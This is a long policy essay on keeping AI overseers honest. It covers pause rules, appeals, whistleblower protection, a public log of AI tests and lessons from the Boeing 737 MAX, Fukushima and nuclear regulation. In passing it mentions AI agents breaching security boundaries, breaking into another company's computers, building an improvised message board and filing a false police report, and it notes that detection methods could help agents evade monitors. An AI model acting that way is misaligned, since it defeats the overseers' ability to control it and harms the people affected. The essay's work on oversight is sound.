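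Narrow triggers limit abuse by tying the power to events that people can check. Rost argues that using an override must not require abilities that the institution holding it lacks. A regulator can confirm that an agent entered another company's computers without permission, but it may never be able to confirm that a model intends to deceive. However, narrow triggers miss dangers that nobody listed. The alert of 27 June, for example, concerned an improvised message board, which few drafters would have thought to include.

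OpenAI's new monitoring rules address that problem by making a pause the default. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on duty in June would have had to justify continuing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and false alarms will add to that. The rule is also internal, so management can relax it.

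Reviews should cover decisions to let a system keep running as well as decisions to stop one. Otherwise an official who halts a safe system will face an inquiry, while one who lets a dangerous system run will face one only if it causes visible harm, and cautious officials will learn to do nothing. The reviewers should not be the people who made the decision, and they should publish their reasons, even if they have to remove technical details.

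Developers need a quick way to appeal wrongful stops, because an ordinary lawsuit can take years and a small company may run out of money before it ends. A judge with technical advisers could hear the case within days, while the stop stays in force, and lift the stop if the overseer cannot show that the conditions for ordering it were met. Part of the hearing would have to be private, because the overseer might have to reveal how it detected the danger, which could help other agents evade detection. Compensating developers for stops ordered in bad faith would discourage abuse, but if overseers also had to pay for every honest mistake, they would be afraid to order short stops on weak evidence, as they are meant to.

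## Who checks the overseers?

A court that can overturn a regulator's order is also an overseer, and somebody could capture it too. A body set up to watch the court would have the same weakness. If every overseer needs another to watch it, the chain either never ends or ends with an overseer that nobody watches.

### Guards in a circle

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. The theory usually assumes that people obey the rules, but in practice someone has to enforce them, and the enforcers have their own interests. The chain of enforcers can end with people who stay honest out of conscience. It can also form a loop, in which a limited number of guardians check one another.

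For example, an AI regulator might inspect evaluators, a parliamentary auditor might inspect the regulator, and the evaluators might publish a yearly review of the auditor's technical work. Nobody in this ring goes unwatched, but it works only under certain conditions:

- Each body can see what the next one does, including the evidence behind its verdicts.
- A bad report costs its subject something, such as money, powers or jobs.
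- Each body loses more by neglecting its duty than it gains by doing its neighbour a favour.
- The bodies can't all join one corrupt deal, and no outsider can dismiss or bribe all of them.

When oversight bodies form a ring in which each checks the next, a body's incentive to do its job depends on whether the others do theirs. Suppose that checking its neighbour costs a body $1 million a year, and that it loses $10 million if its own checker catches it neglecting the job. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of getting caught for neglect is above 10%. That chance is high when every body checks properly, which gives them all a reason to continue, but it falls to zero when nobody checks, so nobody has a reason to start. The large American accounting firms seem to have been stuck in the second state when they reviewed one another's work.

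David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) describes a way to keep a monitor honest without hiring another one. The employer sometimes secretly asks a worker to shirk, and pays the monitor for reporting it. The monitor can't tell this shirking from the real kind, so she has to check every time. An AI regulator could likewise secretly add a model with a known dangerous ability to an evaluator's queue. The method works well against laziness but less well against corruption, because a developer that has captured its evaluator can tell it which models are real submissions.

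A ring that has settled into neglect will probably stay there until information arrives that its members don't control.

### Who uncovers fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds reported between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of detections |
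|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to watch company accounts, together exposed no more frauds than employees did. Others, such as stock analysts and investors betting against the company, exposed the rest.

Among employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other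 industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

The study could count only exposed frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same three researchers, estimates that about two-thirds of frauds go undetected. The estimate is based on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients had new auditors with strong reason to examine the books closely.

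Fraud is also easier to prove than a safety risk. An employee can copy a false invoice, but one who thinks a model is becoming harder to monitor often has only their professional judgement as evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

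The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what led up to the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

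OpenAI says the employees it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It also said they broke the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, a messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

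CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak says the company told him this verbally, without details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' written reasoning visible to people, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

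Wang, by contrast, says the reason OpenAI gave was her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it thinks the three mishandled. It may have sound legal reasons for saying little about former staff. But the dismissals can silence other employees even if OpenAI's account is true. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made a similar accusation, saying OpenAI used a pretext to dismiss him after he took security concerns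 to the board.

Clear rules about what information can be shared would protect both sides. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access", it told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories such as the internal design of models. Under a similar rule, Korbak and Balesni would have known in advance what they could discuss, and OpenAI could have named the category they had breached.

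Insiders' warnings are also useless if they reach only people who don't act on them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they said two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If that is accurate, people inside OpenAI knew about the problem well before the attack, but no outside overseer did.

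### Whom can an employee safely tell?

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter complaining of a lack of whistleblower protection, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It forbids a developer to retaliate against employees for reporting activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate.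 If they show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The Act has two large gaps. First, it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Second, the Act does not protect employees who report to outside evaluators.

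The Act therefore probably did not protect Korbak's conversations with METR. It might have protected his warnings to managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models, if a court found the danger specific and substantial enough.

California could extend the protection to conversations with evaluators fairly easily. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law that creates a registry of AI evaluators and another that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Legislators could add registered evaluators to the list of protected recipients and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. Each added recipient raises the chance of a leak, so the registry would need entry requirements strict enough to keep out a rival company's consultants.

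Rewards would be harder to arrange. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so even a 30% share would bring a whistleblower at most $300,000 per violation. A senior researcher may own company shares worth many times that.

### How a false certificate came to light

Public records can expose a failed overseer without anyone risking a job. The best working example comes from web security.

A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate from a company called a certificate authority. Browsers traditionally accepted a certificate for any site from any authority they trusted, so one careless authority could endanger every site.

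DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits before an intruder broke in during the summer of 2011 and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. The security company Fox-IT found that DigiNotar's public web servers ran outdated software, and that one weak password gave access to all the machines that issued certificates.

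DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it had found, but did not tell the public. The attack came to light in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why his browser was warning him about Gmail. Chrome could detect the false certificate because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used, a protection that most sites lacked. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

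Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which became a published technical specification in 2013. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to public logs, usually at least two with different operators.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically a day. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate.
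3. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one is left for the whole log. The operator signs and publishes this final fingerprint. Nobody can alter or delete an old entry without changing it.
4. Anyone can demand proof that a certificate is in the log. With a million entries, the proof takes only about 20 fingerprints, because each step of combining halves the number left. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.
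5. Independent monitors read the new entries and alert site owners to certificates they never ordered. They can also compare final fingerprints with one another, in case an operator shows different logs to different people.
6. Chrome, Safari and other browsers reject certificates that lack the promises.

The logs make a false certificate hard to hide, though they don't prevent one from being issued. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's sites that Google had never ordered. Symantec reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then found more within minutes by searching the logs, and Symantec reported another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. After further problems, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in 2018.

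Public logs help only if someone reads them. Starting in early 2024, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare without the company's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare's own alerts missed them, and the company learned of them only in September 2025.

### A public log of AI tests

An equivalent for AI would record tests as well as results:

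- the exact version of the model, identified by a fingerprint, and which safeguards were switched on;
- the test, who would run it and who would pay, entered before the test began;
- the evaluator's verdict, with a fingerprint of the full report;
- the reasons for any redaction, and any disagreement between the developer and the evaluator;
- the decision on release, and later corrections.

A developer could repeat a test until it got a pass and publish only that result, much as it might shop around for a lenient verifier. Entering each test in a public log beforehand would prevent this, because the public could see that the other tests took place.

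A full report might explain how to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, and publishing test questions would let developers train models on the answers. Publishing only a fingerprint of the report avoids both problems and lets a court confirm years later that nobody has altered it. But the fingerprint doesn't show outsiders whether the report is alarming, or whether it was false from the start. Nobody outside the developer and the evaluator can recognise a false test score the way Google could recognise a certificate it had never ordered.

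A trusted body could hold the full reports and open them when it had reason to. An opinion piece in Financial Express suggests that an independent security reviewer, rather than the company, decide what to leave out of the public version. The evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement would stay on the record.

AI has no equivalent of web browsers, which force certificate authorities to log their certificates by rejecting unlogged ones. Cloud providers could refuse to run unlogged models, but the largest develop leading models themselves or have invested in companies that do. A legal duty to log models would probably work better.

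Even a plain public promise gives outsiders something to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could notice this without inside access. Incidents are harder to check without a record. A compulsory log would at least have given California a list of incidents to ask about in its dispute with OpenAI.

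### A seat for outsiders

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Tripartism* (1991) to let public-interest groups watch regulators from close up. A chosen group would have three rights:

- to see all the information the regulator has;
- to sit at the table when the regulator and a company negotiate;
- to sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

A company that captured the regulator would also have to win over the group, because the group could bring a case that the regulator had dropped. The group needs all three rights to do this. Without the information it wouldn't know about the case, and without the power to sue it could only complain.

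American workplace safety offers some evidence that such groups can strengthen enforcement. David Weil found in *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) that unionised workplaces got more inspections and higher penalties than similar workplaces without a union. Union workers have representatives who know the law and can accompany the inspector. But union workers see the hazards every day, while an AI watchdog would depend on the documents it received.

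In November 2026 four groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order changing the companies' conduct. The plaintiffs don't have the information a regulator would, and they cite news reports for incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. They may also have to show that they lost money or property, which the law requires of private plaintiffs. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organisation spends countering a harmful practice can count as such a loss.

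Giving an outside group a role in oversight would also give others a reason to capture it. Most such groups depend on donations, which developers can easily afford to make. A group that depended on one developer's money might be lenient with that developer and strict with its rivals. Ideology can have a similar effect. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety research. Such ties don't prove bias, but if all the outside groups came from one movement, they would probably share its blind spots.

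To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the seat by accusing its holder of becoming too lenient. This would be harder with AI because the holder would see trade secrets and dangerous findings that it couldn't show to its members or rivals, so they would struggle to judge its work. Publishing its votes and the cases it asked the regulator to bring would help without revealing the secrets.

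A group can also be too zealous. If it opposed all advanced AI, it might sue over every minor fault a developer disclosed, and developers would soon stop disclosing faults. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this danger too, since they wanted regulators to try cooperation before penalties. A judge could dismiss weak cases early, but the developer would still have to pay its lawyers.

### Mandates that run out

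An overseer with no expiry date keeps its powers until somebody gathers the votes to remove it, and an industry that has captured the overseer will lobby against removal. An expiry date forces a decision about whether the overseer should continue.

An official who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it, much as an auditor has a reason to please the client. The Comptroller General, who heads the US Congress's audit agency, avoids this by serving a single 15-year term, but this also means a poor appointee can stay in office for a long time.

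Very short terms have the opposite problem. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, rotates its leaders after one year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a spokesperson as saying that this would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". A one-year term gives a leader little time to grow too comfortable in the role, but also little time to learn it. A leader whose next job is elsewhere in the same company also has a reason not to make enemies.

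Legislators use "sunset" laws, which close an agency on a set date unless they renew it. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976, and most American states copied it within a few years. Many later repealed or suspended theirs, because reviewing agencies took a great deal of staff time and closed few of them. The reviews may have another weakness, since Stigler's reasoning about concentrated interests suggests that the people most likely to attend a small agency's review are those it regulates.

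The American independent counsel shows both a benefit and a risk of sunset clauses. After the Watergate scandal, Congress created a prosecutor to investigate senior officials with substantial independence from the president, under a law that expired after five years unless renewed. It lapsed in 1992, when many Republicans objected to the investigation of the Iran-Contra affair. Congress revived it in 1994 and let it expire in 1999, after Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton had turned many Democrats against it as well. Expiry ended an office that both parties had come to see as out of control, but it also removed a check on presidents without anyone having to vote against it.

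If an AI overseer's mandate lapsed whenever Congress failed to renew it, a developer could end the agency's authority by stalling the renewal bill, which is much easier than passing a bill to abolish the agency. It would be safer to let the leaders' terms expire while the agency's powers continue, or to extend those powers automatically until Congress holds a recorded vote on renewal.

Renewal of an overseer's term should depend on evidence, such as how many planted faults the overseer caught and how often re-checks contradicted it. Replacing all overseers at once would lose what they had learned about a developer's systems. If three evaluators served staggered three-year terms, one would leave each year and the other two could show the newcomer where to look.

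## What happened when other dangerous industries tried these safeguards?

Aviation, nuclear power and offshore drilling have used versions of most of these safeguards for decades. When the safeguards failed, official inquiries obtained internal emails and questioned the people involved, so the record is much fuller than anything available on AI.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years, it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking because its own staff is limited. Boeing has a unit of its own employees, called designees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs meet the rules. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post defending the system, says the FAA has about 400 certification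 engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers.

The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

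The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions, relying on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

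Boeing's designees knew about several of the dangers years earlier:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four designees knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed.
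- In 2015 a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design.
- In March 2016 Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power to move the tail. Hours later the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Some of this was within the rules. Designees had to check whether a design complied, but in several cases nothing required them to report concerns. An embedded AI evaluator whose contract covers only a fixed list of tests could likewise have no duty to report them.

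Some designees also felt pressure from the company. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

### Capture, or too few engineers?

The House committee called this "regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff wrote the report, but other inquiries agree with much of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) also found signs of "undue pressures" on designees, Insurance Journal reported. The review's panel of 28 included members from nine foreign aviation authorities, according to AirInsight. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests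 when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. By then 346 people had died and the MAX was under international scrutiny, so ordinary carelessness is a poor explanation.

But the FAA's lack of capacity also contributed. The international panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they knew too little about MCAS. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. It blamed gaps in communication and outdated guidance, and found that the system did not make designees independent enough. The FAA probably suffered from both problems, and each made the other worse.

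The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground aircraft. In an internal analysis in December 2018, it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval when they admitted the aircraft, so its mistake had spread to them, but their separate power to ground it helped to limit the damage.

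### What became of the 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA approves each designee individually, a power it had largely given up.
- Managers who interfere with a designee's work face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a command from the pilot.
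- The FAA has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical new features.

An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit so that managers had fewer chances to retaliate against designees. Managers could still retaliate through a designee's pay or ranking for layoffs. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open. One of those two concerns the rule on adding new technology to old designs, which let Boeing certify the MAX as a version of a 1967 aircraft.

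The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. The agency began issuing them itself for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In August 2023, FAA officials tried to return the task to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787 decision.

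In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA then capped production of the MAX (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026). FAA staff were signing the certificate for every new MAX at the time, so they had presumably signed this one. A government signature on the final certificate adds little if nobody has checked the work behind it.

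From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months the two had produced "comparable production quality findings", and on 20 July 2026 it gave the task back to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft. This was a much better test than the three inspections, and AI regulators could copy it by having a developer's testers alternate with outside ones. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and the announcement included no figures. The comparison also didn't cover delegated design work. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an aircraft with it would have passed even a perfect airworthiness check.

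### An investigator with no power to regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes. It began inside the transport department in 1967, and Congress made it fully separate in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's regulators. It publishes what it thinks caused an accident and recommends changes, but it can't ground an aircraft, fine a company or write a rule. The transport department has to reply to each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. By the Board's own count, recipients act on more than 80% of its recommendations.

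Several features probably explain why it has kept its reputation. It never approved the aircraft it investigates, so it has no past decision to defend. It can't block a product, which makes it less worth capturing. Lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over the wording.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticises the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. Within two months the NTSB reported that FAA data showed more than 15,000 cases since October 2021 of helicopters and airliners passing close to each other at that airport.

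It is hard to say how much the Board has improved safety. Deaths per 100 million passengers on American airlines fell by 95% over the two decades before the MAX crashes, but better engines, radar and training also contributed. The Board needs accidents to learn from, and its investigators were still helping Indonesia examine the first MAX crash when the second happened. Its advice can also take years to have an effect. It urged the FAA to deal with explosive vapour in fuel tanks soon after a Boeing 747 exploded near New York in 1996, but the FAA did not issue the main rule until 2008. Manufacturers' engineers take part in the Board's fact-finding because they know the aircraft best, but RAND warned in a 2000 study that this creates conflicts of interest.

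The NTSB is still a separate agency, but it is less secure than it was. In May 2025, Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat. AI has no such body, and OpenAI itself invited the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### Fukushima and the regulator that replaced NISA

Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the utility TEPCO. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

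Parliament appointed an independent commission of ten members, including a seismologist, two lawyers, a journalist and a local resident. It held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. It called the accident "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*.

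The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that NISA did not order TEPCO to fix this. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far above what the plant could withstand. TEPCO gave NISA that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. In the 1990s another Japanese safety body had asked the utilities to draft the argument that plants need not prepare for a long blackout. This resembles the soft capture that Agrell and Gautier describe.

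The commission reasonably blamed organisations and rules more than individuals, but companies under the same captured regulator made different choices, so the public's safety depended on how careful each company chose to be. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the industry ministry. Five commissioners run it, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. The authority can also apply new standards to old reactors. In November 2024 it refused a restart under the new standards for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault underneath it.

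Japan's reactors stood idle for years, partly because of the new reviews and partly because of politics and local opposition, and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that more people died from heating their homes less than from the accident itself. If so, some of the delays were wrongful blocks that led to deaths.

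The authority still exists in 2026, though political pressure on it has grown since the government decided to rely more on nuclear power. In February 2023 it voted 4–1 for rules that let some reactors run beyond 60 years. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, said that no new scientific finding had prompted the change. The public could at least hear his objection, which a single administrator under the ministry might have kept private.

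### Why American plants heed one another

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Roughly every two years a team that includes staff from other companies spends time at each plant, watches the operators at work and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO can't fine a plant or close it, but plants take its grades seriously for several reasons:

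- Chief executives learn one another's results at a private meeting, and nobody wants the worst grade in the room.
- The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.
- After a serious accident at any reactor, federal law can make every reactor owner contribute to the compensation, up to more than $150 million per reactor.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant that ignores INPO.

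Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one nuclear company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry. That shared risk also explains why INPO has worked better than the reviews that large accounting firms gave one another, since a firm that passed a careless rival didn't have to pay the rival's victims.

Shame and insurance premiums did not always make companies fix problems. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and got little response. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a harsh letter, and its two most senior executives left. INPO had known about the problems first, but the company acted only when the regulator used its power to shut the plant.

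INPO also keeps its reports confidential. This makes staff more candid, but the public can't tell whether a grade is generous. Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented the near miss at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where in 2002 workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The previous autumn, the NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection, but then agreed to let it run for several more weeks.

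AI developers could set up something similar, but two of the conditions are missing. No law makes one developer pay for another's accident. AI developers also compete with one another, whereas the American utilities that founded INPO mostly sold power in separate territories at the time and could share their mistakes without helping a competitor. A compulsory insurance pool would make AI developers share the cost of accidents, but they would still want to hide their methods from one another.

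### The US nuclear regulator since 2025

Until 1975, one American agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress then moved safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which is led by five commissioners, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. The NRC's proposed budget for 2027 is $892.3 million, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (2026). That is nearly ninety times the budget of the federal AI testing centre.

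Three changes since 2025 have brought the commission closer to the president:

- **Rules.** Commissioners used to vote on draft rules in public and record their reasons. Michigan Public (2025) reported that they would now vote in private and send the draft to the White House, which has up to 90 days to review it. If the two can't agree, the president decides, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*.
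- **People.** In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran to 2029. He was the first commissioner to be fired in the agency's history, the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes. In WBHM's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Hanson says he was fired "without cause", and a White House spokeswoman says that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction".
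- **Purpose.** An executive order told the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months and to promote nuclear technology as well as safety, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s overhaul of Nuclear Regulatory Commission spurs fears of more delays* describes. This brings back part of the double role that Congress ended in 1975.

The commission is also rewriting much of its rulebook. *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) counts more than 75 planned rulemakings. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reorganizing Following Trump Order* (Natter, 2026) reported a major reorganisation that might finish by the end of September.

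One argument for these changes is that the NRC has approved very few new reactors in decades and may be blocking safe designs. In 2024 Congress also told the commission, with votes from both parties, not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the commission was never wholly independent and that this need not be a problem. The current chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects claims of interference, according to E&E News' *‘Not under attack’*.

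However, the White House's review has slowed some decisions, including a long-awaited rule for fusion plants. Apart from any concern about independence, these delays conflict with the aim of faster licensing. More importantly, outsiders can no longer see what the commissioners wanted before the White House reviewed their decisions. No public evidence shows that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor as a result, but such evidence would take years to appear because serious reactor accidents are rare and most of the new designs haven't been built yet.

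### An agency that sold the oil and policed the rigs

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the money and enforced safety on the rigs. More drilling meant more revenue, so strict safety enforcement worked against another part of the agency's job.

Its staff were also involved in scandals over cocaine, sexual misconduct and self-dealing, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Trump administration to reunite offshore drilling agencies split after Deepwater Horizon spill*. In 2008 the department's inspector general found that about a third of the staff in one Colorado office had taken gifts from the companies that bought the government's oil. A clear example of the revolving door between regulator and industry was an inspector in Louisiana who, according to a 2010 report, checked one company's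 platforms four times while he was negotiating a job there, and recorded no violations.

On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. A presidential commission blamed a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors, and a regulator that lacked the staff, training and political backing to catch them. Four days before the explosion, the regulator had received BP's request to approve its procedure for closing off the well, and approved it the same day. Former directors of the regulator told the commission that revenue issues had taken up most of their time.

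Conflicting duties and a lack of expertise explain the blowout better than the gifts in Colorado, which went to people who sold oil and had nothing to do with inspecting wells. The commission also found that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked.

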